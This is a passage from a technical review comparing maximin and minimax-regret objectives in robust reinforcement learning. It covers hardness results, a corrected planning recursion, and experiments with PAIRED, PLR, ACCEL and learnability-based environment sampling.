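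| Policy | 0.9 and 1 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.4 and 1 | 0.4 and 0 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Right, then the sure 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Right, then the gamble | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The best deterministic policy goes right and takes the sure 0.6. The recursion starts at the junction, where the largest regret is 0.4 for the sure option (if the gamble is worth 1) and 0.6 for the gamble, so it correctly selects the sure option. At the start, going right has a largest gap of 0.3, which occurs if left is worth 0.9 and the gamble is worth 0. Adding the 0.4 from the junction gives 0.7. Going left scores 0.6, so the recursion selects left, whose true largest regret is 1.5 times that of the best policy.

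The 0.7 is impossible because the 0.3 arises only if the gamble is worth 0 and the 0.4 only if it is worth 1. Rigter attributes the error to this mismatch. The recursion takes V*(s′) from the model chosen for the current step but lets a different model govern later steps. The correct formula takes both the optimal value and the remaining regret from the later model.

### Hardness under rectangular uncertainty

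A small repair is unlikely to make the recursion both exact and efficient in general. Engelen, Junges and colleagues proved in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (August 2026) that finding the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard and coNP-hard under (s,a)-rectangularity. A problem is coNP-hard if it is at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. Even checking that a given policy's regret stays below some threshold is coNP-hard. With maximin, by contrast, rectangularity makes optimal policies efficient to compute for standard uncertainty sets, as Grand-Clément explains.

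The difference arises because regret involves two policies, the chosen one and the one it is compared with, and both may use the same uncertain transition. In maximin planning, nature minimizes the single policy's return from each state, however often the policy gets there. To maximize regret, nature has to make a transition bad for the chosen policy and good for the comparison policy. If both use it, the best compromise depends on how often each reaches that state, and so on choices elsewhere. Rectangularity still lets nature choose each transition independently, but the worst choice can't be found one state at a time.

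When the two policies share no uncertain transition, nature can lower one policy's return and raise the other's independently, and Engelen and colleagues confirm that comparing the policies then takes polynomial time. Petrik and colleagues' easy case is tractable because a baseline with known transitions shares no uncertain transition with any other policy.

The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a robust MDP in which nature sets the truth value of each occurrence of each variable separately. One policy earns 1 if every clause of the formula is true. The other picks a variable at random and loses 1 if all its occurrences are consistent. The difference in their returns can reach 2 only if a consistent assignment makes the whole formula true. Otherwise, for a formula with n variables, the difference is at most 2 − 1/n. Finding nature's worst case is therefore as hard as deciding whether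 the formula can be satisfied. A further construction makes the first policy optimal in every model, so this difference becomes the second policy's regret, up to a known constant.

Sharing a transition also affects where the worst case lies. In another example from the paper, an action leads with unknown probability x to a state c and otherwise to a state worth 2, with a discount factor of 1/2. One policy returns from c to the start and tries again, while the other gets nothing from c onwards. Their returns are (1 − x)/(1 − x/4) and 1 − x, so both do worst at x = 1. The difference between them, x(1 − x)/(4 − x), is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a search that tried only these extreme values would find no difference. The difference peaks at about 0.07, when x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54.

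### Does input size explain the contradiction?

The withdrawn claim and the hardness result might seem compatible because they use different inputs. The algorithm of Rigter and colleagues takes a list of complete models, while the hardness result assumes a short description of the uncertainty at each state and action. Twenty actions with two possible outcomes each need only twenty such descriptions, but the list would contain over a million models. An exact method could therefore run in time polynomial in the length of the list without contradicting the theorem. Checking a given policy's regret is easy with a list, because the planner can compute V* and V for each model and subtract.

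But the original claim is false regardless of input size. In the junction example, the list contains all four models, and the recursion still chooses the wrong policy because it combines optimal values and regrets from different models.

The correction in Rigter's thesis cites a 2016 hardness theorem by Petrik and colleagues as a reason not to expect a scalable exact method. That theorem covers regret against a fixed baseline, and according to Engelen and colleagues, its proof works only if the policies are restricted. Engelen and colleagues prove the result without that restriction and extend it to regret against the optimal policy, so the thesis's doubt about a scalable exact method is better supported now than in 2022.

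### Holding the model fixed for n steps

Independent uncertainty is often unrealistic. If an underwater vehicle meets a strong northward current, the current a few hundred metres away is probably similar. An adversary that can switch models at every step could reverse the current each time the vehicle moves, so the policy would be trained on currents that do not occur in real seas.

Rigter and colleagues limit this switching with options, policies that run for a fixed number of steps n. The planner chooses an option, and the adversary chooses one model that applies until the option ends. Both then choose again from the state the agent has reached. With n = 1 the adversary can switch at every step, and as n grows the problem approaches true minimax regret over the list of models. For any n, the computed value is an upper bound on the policy's largest regret, and multiplying n by a whole number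 never loosens the best achievable bound. In the junction example, n = 2 covers the whole task, so the adversary must commit to one model and the planner correctly goes right and takes the guaranteed 0.6.

The correction does not affect these bounds. Longer options take more computation, because each one requires solving a mixed-integer program whose size grows exponentially with n. If every state can lead to k others, the program must include up to kⁿ states at the end of the option.

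### Experiments with coupled uncertainties

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem:

- **Disaster rescue:** a robot crosses a grid containing swamps and obstacles, and knows only the regions in which they lie.
- **Underwater glider:** a vehicle crosses part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6 am and 6 pm, with ocean forecasts for 12 different hours as the candidate models. Shallow water with strong currents costs extra.
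- **Medical treatment:** a planner chooses among three treatments on successive days for a patient whose response to each is uncertain. The patient's health on the last day determines the cost.

The rescue and medical problems each used 15 sampled models. The researchers generated 250 medical problems, and 25 problems for each size of the other two. For each problem, they divided every method's largest regret by the worst method's, so lower scores are better and 1 is the worst. The table shows the averages.

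| Planning method | Disaster rescue | Underwater glider | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, n = 1, deterministic | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.596 |
| Regret, n = 1, randomized | 0.353 | 0.557 | 0.529 |
| Regret, n = 3, deterministic | 0.297 | 0.504 | 0.497 |
| Myopic regret, n = 1, deterministic | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.906 |
| Maximin | 0.661 | 0.652 | 0.596 |
| Optimal policy for the average model | 0.578 | 0.681 | 0.641 |
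| Best of the policies optimal for one model | 0.647 | 0.566 | 0.557 |

The maximin policy has more regret than the three-step regret policy in every domain, and more than twice as much in disaster rescue. It also has more regret than the policy chosen by solving each model separately and keeping the solution that performs best across the others, though the difference is tiny in disaster rescue. Myopic regret, the leading method before this paper, does worst.

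The change of objective explains only part of the improvement. With n = 1 and no randomizing, the regret method ties with maximin on medical treatment and is only moderately better on the other two problems. Randomizing or using longer options accounts for most of the remaining gain. The comparison does not include maximin planning with three-step options, which would also stop its adversary from switching models at every step. The results also omit worst-case returns, so they don't show how far the regret policies fall below the maximin guarantee.

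The advantage persisted on 100 newly sampled models per problem, though it shrank in all three domains. The three-step policy scored 0.348 against 0.643 for maximin in disaster rescue, 0.652 against 0.718 for the glider and 0.625 against 0.677 for medical treatment. Planning took longer, about 78 seconds for a medical problem compared with under 4 for maximin. The mixed-integer program of Ahmed and colleagues also did well on the problems it finished, but it found no solution to the medical problems within ten minutes.

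### Portfolios and adaptation after deployment

All these methods commit to one policy before anyone knows the true model. If the model stays fixed after deployment, the agent can learn something about it by acting. Engelen and colleagues propose preparing a small portfolio of policies in advance and choosing among them as evidence comes in. They measure a portfolio Π by

max_θ [V*(θ) − max_{π ∈ Π} V(π, θ)]

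which is the regret of its best member in the worst model.

Their introductory example is an actuator, such as a motor, with an unknown slip level p between 0 and 1. The operator can set its calibration c to any multiple of 1/8 from 0 to 1, and the actuator succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². The regret of a calibration is therefore its squared distance from p minus that of the closest available setting.

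The best single choice is c = 1/2. Its regret is largest when p is 0 or 1, where a perfect setting exists and 1/2 is off by 1/2, so the regret is 1/4. Randomizing doesn't help, because spreading the calibration around its average only adds to the expected squared error. With the portfolio {0, 1/2, 1}, the worst slip levels are 1/4 and 3/4, where the nearest member is off by 1/4 and the regret is 1/16. Adding 1/4 and 3/4 to the portfolio reduces the largest error to 1/8 and the worst regret to 1/64. Each halving of the spacing cuts the worst regret to a quarter, and a portfolio of all nine settings has no regret.

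These figures assume that the operator picks the right member, which takes data. If p is 0.2, calibration 0 succeeds 96 per cent of the time and calibration 1/2 succeeds 91 per cent. The operator would need roughly 200 trials of each before the expected difference was twice its standard error. A larger portfolio contains a better policy for each slip level, but its neighbouring members are harder to tell apart. Choosing the wrong neighbour also lowers the success rate by less than it would in a smaller portfolio.

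Engelen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a drone flying in wind and of a data centre's cooling system. They divided the range of each of two unknown parameters into ten intervals, which gave 100 cells, and computed an optimal policy for the centre of each cell. They then grouped policies with similar regrets across the cells and kept one from each group. In the data centre, the largest regret over 1,000 random parameter settings fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. The maximum possible return was 2,080, so even the single policy lost less than 1 per cent of it, and adaptation could add little. The true largest regrets may also be higher, because random settings can miss the worst case.

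To choose a policy online, a standard algorithm tried each candidate and gradually favoured those with high returns. With ten policies, it identified the best one in only about half the runs after 10,000 trials of 100 steps each. The policy it recommended by then was almost as good as the best one, but running that many trials might be impractical for a robot that could break during them.

Checking a portfolio's worst regret under (s,a)-rectangularity is also computationally hard. It is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers, which is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. The practical method therefore relies on a grid and random tests instead of a proof.

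Adaptation can nevertheless remove regret that no single policy can avoid. In the T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues, any single policy that can't see the goal has a maximum regret of at least 1. A portfolio of "always turn left" and "always turn right" has zero regret because it contains an optimal policy for each maze, and one attempt is enough to show which to use. This works only if the goal stays on the same side in later episodes. If it moves each time, experience from one episode doesn't help in the next, and the agent must again choose a single policy for all the models.

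## Experiments that train with both objectives

A planner with a list of candidate models can compute regret exactly, and Rigter and colleagues' policies optimized for regret had lower worst-case regret than their maximin policies. The comparison is harder with neural networks, because the adversary may miss the worst environment and regret can only be estimated. A few studies have compared agents trained against a maximin adversary with agents trained against a regret adversary in the same environments. The maximin-trained agents did badly in almost all of these studies, but PAIRED, which uses a regret adversary, often did worse than plain domain randomization.

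### The PAIRED mazes

Dennis and colleagues made their maximin baseline by removing the antagonist from PAIRED. The adversary still placed objects in the same way, but its reward was now the negative of the protagonist's average return. They ran the same search over training settings for both adversaries. The mazes were on a 15 × 15 grid with a solid border, which left 169 cells for the start, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks. Domain randomization placed all of these uniformly at random.

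The PAIRED adversary began with few blocks and short routes, then added blocks and lengthened the routes as the two agents improved. Its agents eventually solved mazes whose shortest route averaged about 15 steps. The maximin adversary gained nothing by leaving a route to the goal, and the routes in the mazes its agent solved stayed about as short as under domain randomization. A maximin version with three adversaries and three agents, matched at random for each episode, did no better.

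PAIRED's success depended on how the adversary placed objects. When the adversary instead went through all 169 cells in order, choosing a wall, the start, the goal or nothing for each, the average solved route fell to about 2 steps. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind mostly produces impossible mazes. If so, neither agent succeeds, and the regret reward, though it doesn't favor impossible mazes, gives the adversary no signal to learn from.

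To test transfer, Dennis and colleagues trained five policies per method from different seeds and gave each policy ten attempts at mazes it had never seen. All three methods handled an unfamiliar number of blocks, although maximin did significantly worse with 50. The differences were larger on the hand-designed mazes. On Labyrinth, a spiral, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, maximin's in 10 per cent and domain randomization's in none. On Maze, where an agent has to back out of dead ends, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18 per cent of attempts and the others in none.

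Those percentages correspond to 20, 5 and 0 successes out of 50 on Labyrinth, and to 9, 0 and 0 on Maze. Each figure comes from only five policies, so the exact rates are uncertain. The training settings also came from a search that used another labyrinth and another maze for validation, so the test mazes had new layouts but were of a familiar type. In the settings that transferred best, both PAIRED agents trained on regret, although training on the ordinary maze reward had produced more complex behaviour.

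Two variants of PAIRED replaced the fixed antagonist with whichever agent scored best in the current maze. Both transferred less well than the original but better than maximin and domain randomization. Dennis and colleagues attribute the drop to the adversary being unable to coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing.

### Torques on Hopper

The experiment closest to RARL uses the simulated one-legged robot Hopper. At every time step, the adversary adds a torque to each joint. Dennis and colleagues trained the agents for 100 iterations without an adversary, then raised the adversary's strength from 0.1 to 1.0 times the agent's own over 300 iterations.

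Both adversaries lowered the agent's return during this ramp. Afterwards, the maximin agent's return fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training, while PAIRED's agent continued to earn reward. When Dennis and colleagues then changed Hopper's mass and friction, the maximin policy performed poorly and PAIRED's policy was more robust. The paper reports these results only as graphs.

This is weak evidence against RARL as Pinto and colleagues published it, because they capped the adversary's force. The Hopper baseline had no limit chosen to keep the task feasible once the ramp ended. The paper's main text says the constraints were removed, but its appendix says training continued at full strength, so the torques may still have been limited to the agent's own strength. A fairer baseline would have tried several limits, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and kept the one that did best on separate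 validation settings. Even the maximin policy from the middle of the ramp might have transferred better than the one left after the collapse.

Dennis and colleagues conclude that maximin training fails when nobody tunes the constraints carefully. This gives PAIRED a practical advantage, because a suitable limit is hard to guess for a new robot. But an engineer who has already found a good limit can't tell from their conclusion whether to switch to PAIRED.

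The Hopper adversary also observes less than RARL's, which observes the robot's state and can push hardest when the robot is off balance. The Hopper adversary observes only the time step, so it chooses its torques without information about what the robot is doing. This makes regret simple to measure, because both PAIRED agents receive the same torques and a difference in their returns reflects a difference in their policies. If the adversary reacted to each robot's state, the two agents would receive different torques as soon as their movements diverged. One could still define θ as the adversary's whole rule for choosing torques, but an agent could then score better partly by reaching states where the rule produces weaker torques.

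PAIRED also had to simulate a second agent. The Hopper experiment has no domain randomization baseline, so it can't show whether choosing torques by regret is better than drawing them at random.

### Where PAIRED loses to randomization and replay

Jiang and colleagues repeated the maze comparison with ten training runs per method and eight kinds of test maze. Every method could place up to 25 blocks and trained for 250 million steps. An agent that reaches the goal quickly gets a return close to 1. The average test returns were 0.0 for maximin, 0.2 for PAIRED, 0.4 for domain randomization and 0.6 for robust PLR, which trains only on stored high-regret environments. Maximin scored no higher than 0.1 on any maze. PAIRED beat maximin, as it had in 2020, but this time it did worse than domain randomization.

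The number of blocks probably explains much of this reversal. According to Jiang and colleagues, the 2020 domain randomization baseline used only 25 blocks, half as many as PAIRED's adversary could place. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, domain randomization again did better than PAIRED. After 500 million steps, domain randomization and the replay methods solved almost every test maze, because random mazes with that many blocks contain enough corridors and dead ends to learn from. The zero scores for domain randomization in 2020 are therefore weak evidence about random sampling in general.

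PAIRED also took the longest to train. Training for 250 million steps took about 40 hours with domain randomization, 50 with maximin, 100 with replay and 160 with PAIRED. Both forms of PLR overtook the original PAIRED agents well before 250 million steps, although those agents had trained for 3 billion steps.

The gap was larger in a car-racing task. Jiang and colleagues tested the agents on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, where PAIRED averaged 19 points, domain randomization 341 and robust PLR 534. As in the later study by Mediratta and colleagues, PAIRED's adversary had exploited the antagonist's lead over the protagonist too heavily. Storing and replaying the adversary's best tracks raised PAIRED's score to 293, still below domain randomization. These results include no maximin baseline.

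Jiang and colleagues also recorded each agent's lowest return in ten attempts at every track. Robust PLR's lowest return was higher than that of the other methods on many tracks, including the difficult Russian and American circuits. In this experiment, training on high-regret environments improved the returns a maximin designer cares about, at least on tracks that a good driver can finish.

### ACCEL: editing environments

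Robust PLR can only store what its random generator happens to produce. ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels, makes small changes to environments that have already proved useful. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*. In the maze task it works as follows:

1. A generator produces simple environments, such as empty rooms. The agent runs in them without learning, and the program stores those with high estimated regret.
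2. The agent trains on an environment from the store.
3. The program makes a few random edits to that environment, such as adding or removing a wall block or moving the goal.
4. The agent runs in the edited environment without learning, and the program stores it if its estimated regret is high enough.

The method assumes that similar environments usually have similar regret. An exception is when one extra block closes the only route and reduces the regret to zero, but the program can then discard the edited maze. The edits it keeps accumulate over many rounds, so the mazes grow complicated without any direct reward for complexity.

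Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL on BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that crosses stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground, with eight parameters controlling the terrain. They trained each method ten times and averaged the returns over six kinds of test terrain. The table shows these averages beside the earlier results of Jiang and colleagues.

| Training method | Mazes, 25 blocks | Car racing | BipedalWalker |
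|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin adversary | 0.0 | not run | −6.3 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 | −2.9 |
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 | 61.1 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 | 102.5 |
| ACCEL | not run | not run | 202.8 |

The difference between PAIRED and maximin on BipedalWalker is negligible, given standard errors of 14.5 and 24.6. Both trained agents that could walk on the easiest terrain, where their average returns were 206.5 and 154.3. On four of the five harder terrains, both averages were clearly negative or close to zero, and on rough ground they were −5.1 and −1.2. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that agents faced with mostly hopeless terrain learn to stand still to avoid the 100-point penalty for falling.

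PAIRED and ACCEL both aim for high regret, so the objective can't explain the gap of more than 200 points between them. ACCEL finds environments by random edits, whereas PAIRED trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. On this task, the search method mattered far more than the choice between return and regret. A maximin version of replay, like the one Beukman and colleagues ran on tasks with a lot of unavoidable regret, would help separate the effects of search method and objective, but in ordinary mazes it would probably fill its store with mazes with no route to the goal.

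Starting with easy terrain also contributed to ACCEL's score. When the generator instead used the same wide ranges as domain randomization, ACCEL's average fell from 202.8 to 140.9, and it lost more than half of its lead over robust PLR. The easy start made little difference in the maze task, where ACCEL solved 90 per cent of the test mazes with it and 88 per cent without it. Robust PLR solved 71 per cent and domain randomization 62 per cent.

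In the same maze comparison, PAIRED scores 39 per cent and maximin 5 per cent, but Parker-Holder and colleagues took these figures from Jiang and colleagues' earlier experiments instead of retraining the methods. Some of the figures don't match the published 25-block results. For example, on a variant of the sixteen-room maze, PAIRED scores 0.53 in one table and 0.0 in the other. The ranking is the same in both tables, but the size of PAIRED's advantage over maximin is uncertain.

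Maximin scored higher than PAIRED in some tests. It did better on four of the six BipedalWalker terrains, though its average return was negative on all four. In a small grid, it scored 0.11 against PAIRED's 0.06 with 20 lava tiles, but 0.05 against 0.12 with ten. Both were far below ACCEL, which scored 0.35 and 0.49. Maximin and PAIRED did so poorly in these tests that their ranking is weak evidence about their objectives.

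A maximin objective can produce useful terrain if someone sets limits by hand to exclude terrain that is too hard. POET, an earlier method that evolves terrain and walkers together, keeps only terrain on which the walker's return is between 50 and 300. Parker-Holder and colleagues did not retrain POET because of the computation required, but they tested ACCEL's agents on six of its hardest terrain settings. Average success ranged from 0 to 12 per cent. POET trains specialists for particular terrains while ACCEL trains one agent for all of them, so the scores don't show which objective is better, but they do show that ACCEL's agents usually fail on some terrain that a walker can cross.

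### Do the scores measure regret?

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist. They estimate regret from the agent's own episodes, with the help of a value network that predicts future return. One common score, positive value loss, measures how far episodes go better than the network predicted. Another, called MaxMC, uses the highest return R_max that the agent has ever achieved in the environment:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ [R_max − V̂(o_t)]

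where T is the length of the episode and V̂(o_t) is the network's prediction from the observation at step t. If R_max were the best achievable return and the predictions were accurate, the score would resemble regret. Both conditions can fail. Suppose an agent always solves a maze for a return of 0.9, but the network predicts 0.6 throughout. MaxMC gives this maze a score of 0.3, although the true regret is zero. For a solvable maze that the agent has never finished, R_max is 0. If the network predicts 0.1, the score is −0.1, although the true regret could be 0.9.

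Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) showed in *No Regrets* that this problem occurs in practice. They built JaxNav, a simulated navigation task in which a wheeled robot steers between obstacles using distance readings from a laser scanner. For the best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC, they collected 2,500 environments on which its success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Scores that measured regret would have fallen as the success rate rose in solvable environments, but these scores rose with it, with a correlation of 0.61 for MaxMC and 0.51 for positive value loss. The agent therefore did much of its training on environments it had already mastered.

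The analysis covers one agent in one task, and Rutherford and colleagues only hypothesize that inaccurate value predictions are the cause. Their robot sees little of its surroundings, which makes prediction hard. The scores may work better where the agent can see more. But most of the evidence for regret-based replay comes from mazes where the agent's view is also narrow, so good results there don't prove that the methods selected high-regret environments.

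Rutherford and colleagues instead used learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in an environment. The score is 0 if the agent always fails or always succeeds, 0.09 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and a maximum of 0.25 if it succeeds half the time. One justification is that p reflects how often the agent has a successful episode to learn from, and 1 − p reflects how much it could still improve.

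Sampling for Learnability (SFL) typically tests the current policy on 5,000 random environments and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability scores. For the next 50 updates, half of the training environments come from this collection and half are new random ones. SFL then discards the collection and builds another, because environments that the policy solved only some of the time may now be easy.

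SFL does not aim at minimax regret. In a success-or-failure task, a solvable environment where the agent always fails has the largest possible regret but zero learnability. A high learnability score also doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. In the T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues, an agent that can't see the goal and turns at random succeeds half the time, so those mazes keep the maximum learnability score. The half of SFL's training environments chosen at random would still include ordinary mazes.

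### Testing on the worst solvable environments

Earlier studies mostly tested agents on a few hand-designed mazes or terrains. Rutherford and colleagues objected that such a selection is arbitrary and doesn't test the main promise of minimax regret, which is good behaviour in the worst solvable environment. They instead sample 10,000 random solvable environments, run the agent ten times in each, and then run it again in the fraction α with the lowest success rates. The score is the average success rate in the repeat runs, a form of CVaR. They leave the first runs out of the score because some environments fall in the lowest fraction only through bad luck, and counting those runs would make the agent look worse than it is.

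On JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of 10,000 environments, but SFL did better than the others over a wide range of smaller fractions of the set. In 9,355 environments, SFL and domain randomization both had success rates between 90% and 100%. In another 70, SFL was in that range and domain randomization was between 0% and 10%, while the reverse never happened. These 70 environments change the average by less than one percentage point, but they are a large share of the 179 in which domain randomization was between 0% and 10%.

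The standard maze task gave a similar result. Most methods performed about equally well on the hand-designed mazes, but SFL was significantly better on the worst environments from the random sample. With four robots moving at once, SFL beat domain randomization, but the existing regret methods did not. In most of these comparisons, Rutherford and colleagues accounted for SFL's extra scoring runs by giving it fewer updates where the runs took appreciable time.

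Another experiment tested what would happen if the regret estimate were accurate. An idealized method sampled only solvable environments and scored each by 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. This score is close to true regret when only success counts. The idealized method was the only one to match SFL on both the worst environments and the hand-designed set. With unsolvable environments included, the same score did poorly, because 1 − p is highest when success is impossible. This is good evidence that faulty estimates, and not the regret objective itself, limited PLR and ACCEL on this task. The comparison in the main paper includes neither PAIRED nor a maximin adversary, so it doesn't show how much worse a maximin agent would have done under the stricter test.

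Learnability applies to fewer tasks than regret. It needs tasks with deterministic dynamics that end in clear success or failure, and a walking robot's return has no obvious threshold between the two. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of returns across repeated attempts in such cases, but they did not test this.

### Better estimates for rare, difficult environments

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, by Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, studies mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both and walk to the goal. In a few, the door blocks every route and the agent must fetch the key first. The agent most needs to practise these mazes, but positive value loss is higher for episodes that went better than expected, and MaxMC can't identify a difficult maze until the agent has done well there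 at least once.

Mead and colleagues look for the most promising point that the agent reached in an episode. If the value predictions are correct and the environment is deterministic, an optimal policy could return to that point and do at least as well from there. This gives a lower bound on regret from the starting state s₀:

regret ≥ max_t [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗV(sₜ)] − V(s₀)

Here V(sₜ) is the current policy's true expected return from the state at step t, and for t = 0 the expression in brackets is V(s₀). Suppose the agent starts with an expected return of 0.3, collects the key and reaches a state where its expected return is 0.8, then wanders off and fails. With no discounting and no reward along the way, the regret must be at least 0.5, even though the episode earned nothing. The score they use, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), replaces the true values with network predictions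 and averages similar estimates over different time spans and steps of the episode.

Predictions can be too optimistic, so an unsolvable maze might score highly. To prevent this, MNA assigns zero to any environment that the agent has never solved. This rule also excludes solvable mazes that the agent cannot yet solve. PAIRED likewise misses such mazes when neither of its agents can reach the goal, and learnability misses them whenever p is zero. All these methods therefore need a lucky success before they can concentrate on a hard environment, whereas the minimax-regret guarantee assumes that the adversary can identify high regret without one.

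Mead and colleagues combine MNA with an adversary that builds the maze while the agent explores it. The adversary fills in only the parts that come into view, so it can get a reward soon after each choice rather than at the end of the episode. They report that MNA improves on the older scores and that the combined method matches or exceeds replay in small environments. The combined method's advantage grows with the size of the environment, since random generation rarely produces the mazes that replay would need. Replay's earlier success over trained adversaries may therefore apply mainly to environments small enough for random search.

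### Learning the wrong goal

Domain randomization can also produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose an agent should find a piece of cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top corner in 999 of 1,000 training mazes. If finding the cheese earns a reward of 1, an agent that always runs to that corner loses only 0.001 in average return, and ordinary training might never correct it. Its regret in the remaining maze is 1, so an adversary that looks for high regret would show that maze much more often.

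Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent learns to pursue a substitute for the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with regret-based methods in grid worlds where the intended goal and a simpler substitute usually coincide. Agents trained by domain randomization learned to pursue the substitute. Agents trained with regret-based methods did so less, although these methods did not find a minimax-regret policy in every case. The results support regret over average return, but they do not compare regret with maximin. They also depend on the training set containing some environments that distinguish the two goals, because a method cannot select an environment that the generator never produces.

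### The missing robot experiment

None of these studies tests RARL with a tuned force limit, active domain randomization and a current regret method on the same robot task. Dennis and colleagues come closest with their Hopper experiments, but they did not tune the maximin adversary's limit, and replay methods have since outperformed PAIRED, their regret method. Parker-Holder and colleagues varied terrain instead of forces and mention active domain randomization only as related work. Their walker is still used as a benchmark, for example in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which follows their ACCEL configuration for it. Vinitsky and colleagues compared adversaries with domain randomization on simulated robots but ran no regret method, and Mehta and colleagues ran neither RARL nor a regret method.

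A fair experiment would have to use the same uncertainty set for every method. RARL normally chooses forces that change at every step, while active domain randomization chooses constants such as friction. On Hopper, θ could cover both by including the torso's mass, the ground friction and a schedule of joint torques below a fixed limit. Researchers would also need to count all the simulation each method uses, including the reference episodes of active domain randomization and the trial runs that score environments for replay.

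Measuring regret would take extra training. One option is to train a specialist policy at each of a few dozen test settings and use its return to estimate V*(θ). Each method's average return, lowest return and largest regret could then be measured on the same settings. Rutherford and colleagues' test on the worst fraction of settings would make the result less sensitive to one odd setting, but for Hopper it would have to use returns or regret instead of success rates.

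## The promises of each objective on one small problem

An experiment on a real task tests an objective together with the algorithm used to optimize it. A table of known returns leaves out the algorithm, so it shows which policy each objective would favor if training worked perfectly. The invented table below gives the returns of three policies for a walking robot that may meet pushes of four strengths. Sprint is a fast stride, steady is a slower one with wider steps, and brace is a crouched shuffle.

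| Policy | No pushes | Light | Moderate | Extreme | Average | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 100 | 90 | 20 | 0 | 52.5 | 0 | 40 |
| Steady | 75 | 65 | 60 | 2 | 50.5 | 2 | 25 |
| Brace | 30 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 23.75 | 5 | 70 |
| Best achievable | 100 | 90 | 60 | 5 | | | |

The uniform average picks sprint, maximin picks brace and minimax regret picks steady. Sprint falls 40 points short of the best return under moderate pushes, and brace falls 70 short without pushes, while steady is never more than 25 short. Choosing brace over steady loses 45 points without pushes to gain 3 under pushes that make every policy fail. As Engelen and colleagues point out, a low worst-case return can mean either that the policy is poor or that the environment is hard for all policies.

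CVaR over the worst half of cases also favors steady, which averages 31, against 17.5 for brace and 10 for sprint. If the four kinds of push are equally likely, steady has the highest CVaR for every worst fraction between 0.275 and 0.92. Computing CVaR doesn't require V*, but it does require probabilities for the pushes.

An agent can lower its worst regret further by randomizing before each episode, choosing sprint with probability 5/13 and steady with probability 8/13. Its expected regret is about 15.4 both with no pushes and with moderate pushes, and no other mixture has a lower maximum expected regret. Randomizing does not help under maximin, because brace already has the highest return under extreme pushes.

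In the regret game, the adversary's best strategy is to leave the robot alone in 8/13 of episodes and push it moderately in the rest, so the agent never practises against extreme pushes. The minimax-regret guarantee still applies to extreme pushes, but the best achievable return under them is 5, so a regret of 15.4 would allow a return as low as −10.4.

Active domain randomization has no entry in the table because its samplers respond to how the robot moves, not to its return. The agent maximizes its average return over the pushes they propose. If they proposed moderate and extreme pushes equally often, the agent would choose steady. It would choose brace only if more than 10 in 11 pushes were extreme and the rest moderate, which could happen if the samplers collapsed onto hopeless settings, as they did in LunarLander.

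### Removing one kind of push

Without the extreme pushes, the lowest returns are 20 for sprint, 60 for steady and 30 for brace, so maximin also picks steady. A well-chosen uncertainty set can therefore lead maximin to the same choice as minimax regret, without any estimate of V*. The force limit in RARL restricts the uncertainty set in this way, but it must be set correctly. If it excluded moderate pushes as well, maximin would pick sprint, which returns at least 90 in the two remaining environments but only 20 under a moderate push.

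*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes the same problem in infrastructure planning, where one disaster scenario can determine the worst-case choice. Minimax regret avoids this, but it also depends on which scenarios the planner includes. In the small problem, if the moderate pushes are removed and the extreme ones kept, sprint's largest regret falls to 5 and minimax regret picks sprint.

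Anderson and Zachary prove that if a decision consists of n continuous quantities and the costs are suitably convex, at most n + 1 scenarios determine either choice. A mixture of three policies has two free weights, so at most three kinds of push can matter. For maximin, the extreme pushes alone determine the choice. Both rules avoid assigning probabilities, but their results depend on a handful of scenarios that someone had to select.

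Tables of random costs show roughly how much the choice of rule affects the average cost. Anderson and Zachary considered two equally likely scenarios and three decisions, with every cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they minimized the highest cost and 0.329 when they minimized the largest regret. Minimizing the average cost gives 0.325, so minimax regret is only slightly worse here. These tables contain no systematic disasters, which would widen the gap, and no safety limits, which would make average cost the wrong measure.

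### Adding the same reward for every policy

Suppose the designer adds 50 points to every return under extreme pushes. The robot's abilities have not changed, and the bonus is the same whatever it does. The lowest returns become 20 for sprint, 52 for steady and 30 for brace, so maximin switches from brace to steady. All the regrets stay the same. If c(θ) is a bonus that depends only on the environment, it raises V*(θ) and V(π, θ) equally and cancels:

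[V*(θ) + c(θ)] − [V(π, θ) + c(θ)] = V*(θ) − V(π, θ)

The ranking of policies by average also stays the same, because every policy's average rises by the same 12.5 points. Lecture slides on games against nature from Delft University of Technology (2010) call this property bonus invariance and list Wald's rule among the rules that violate it.

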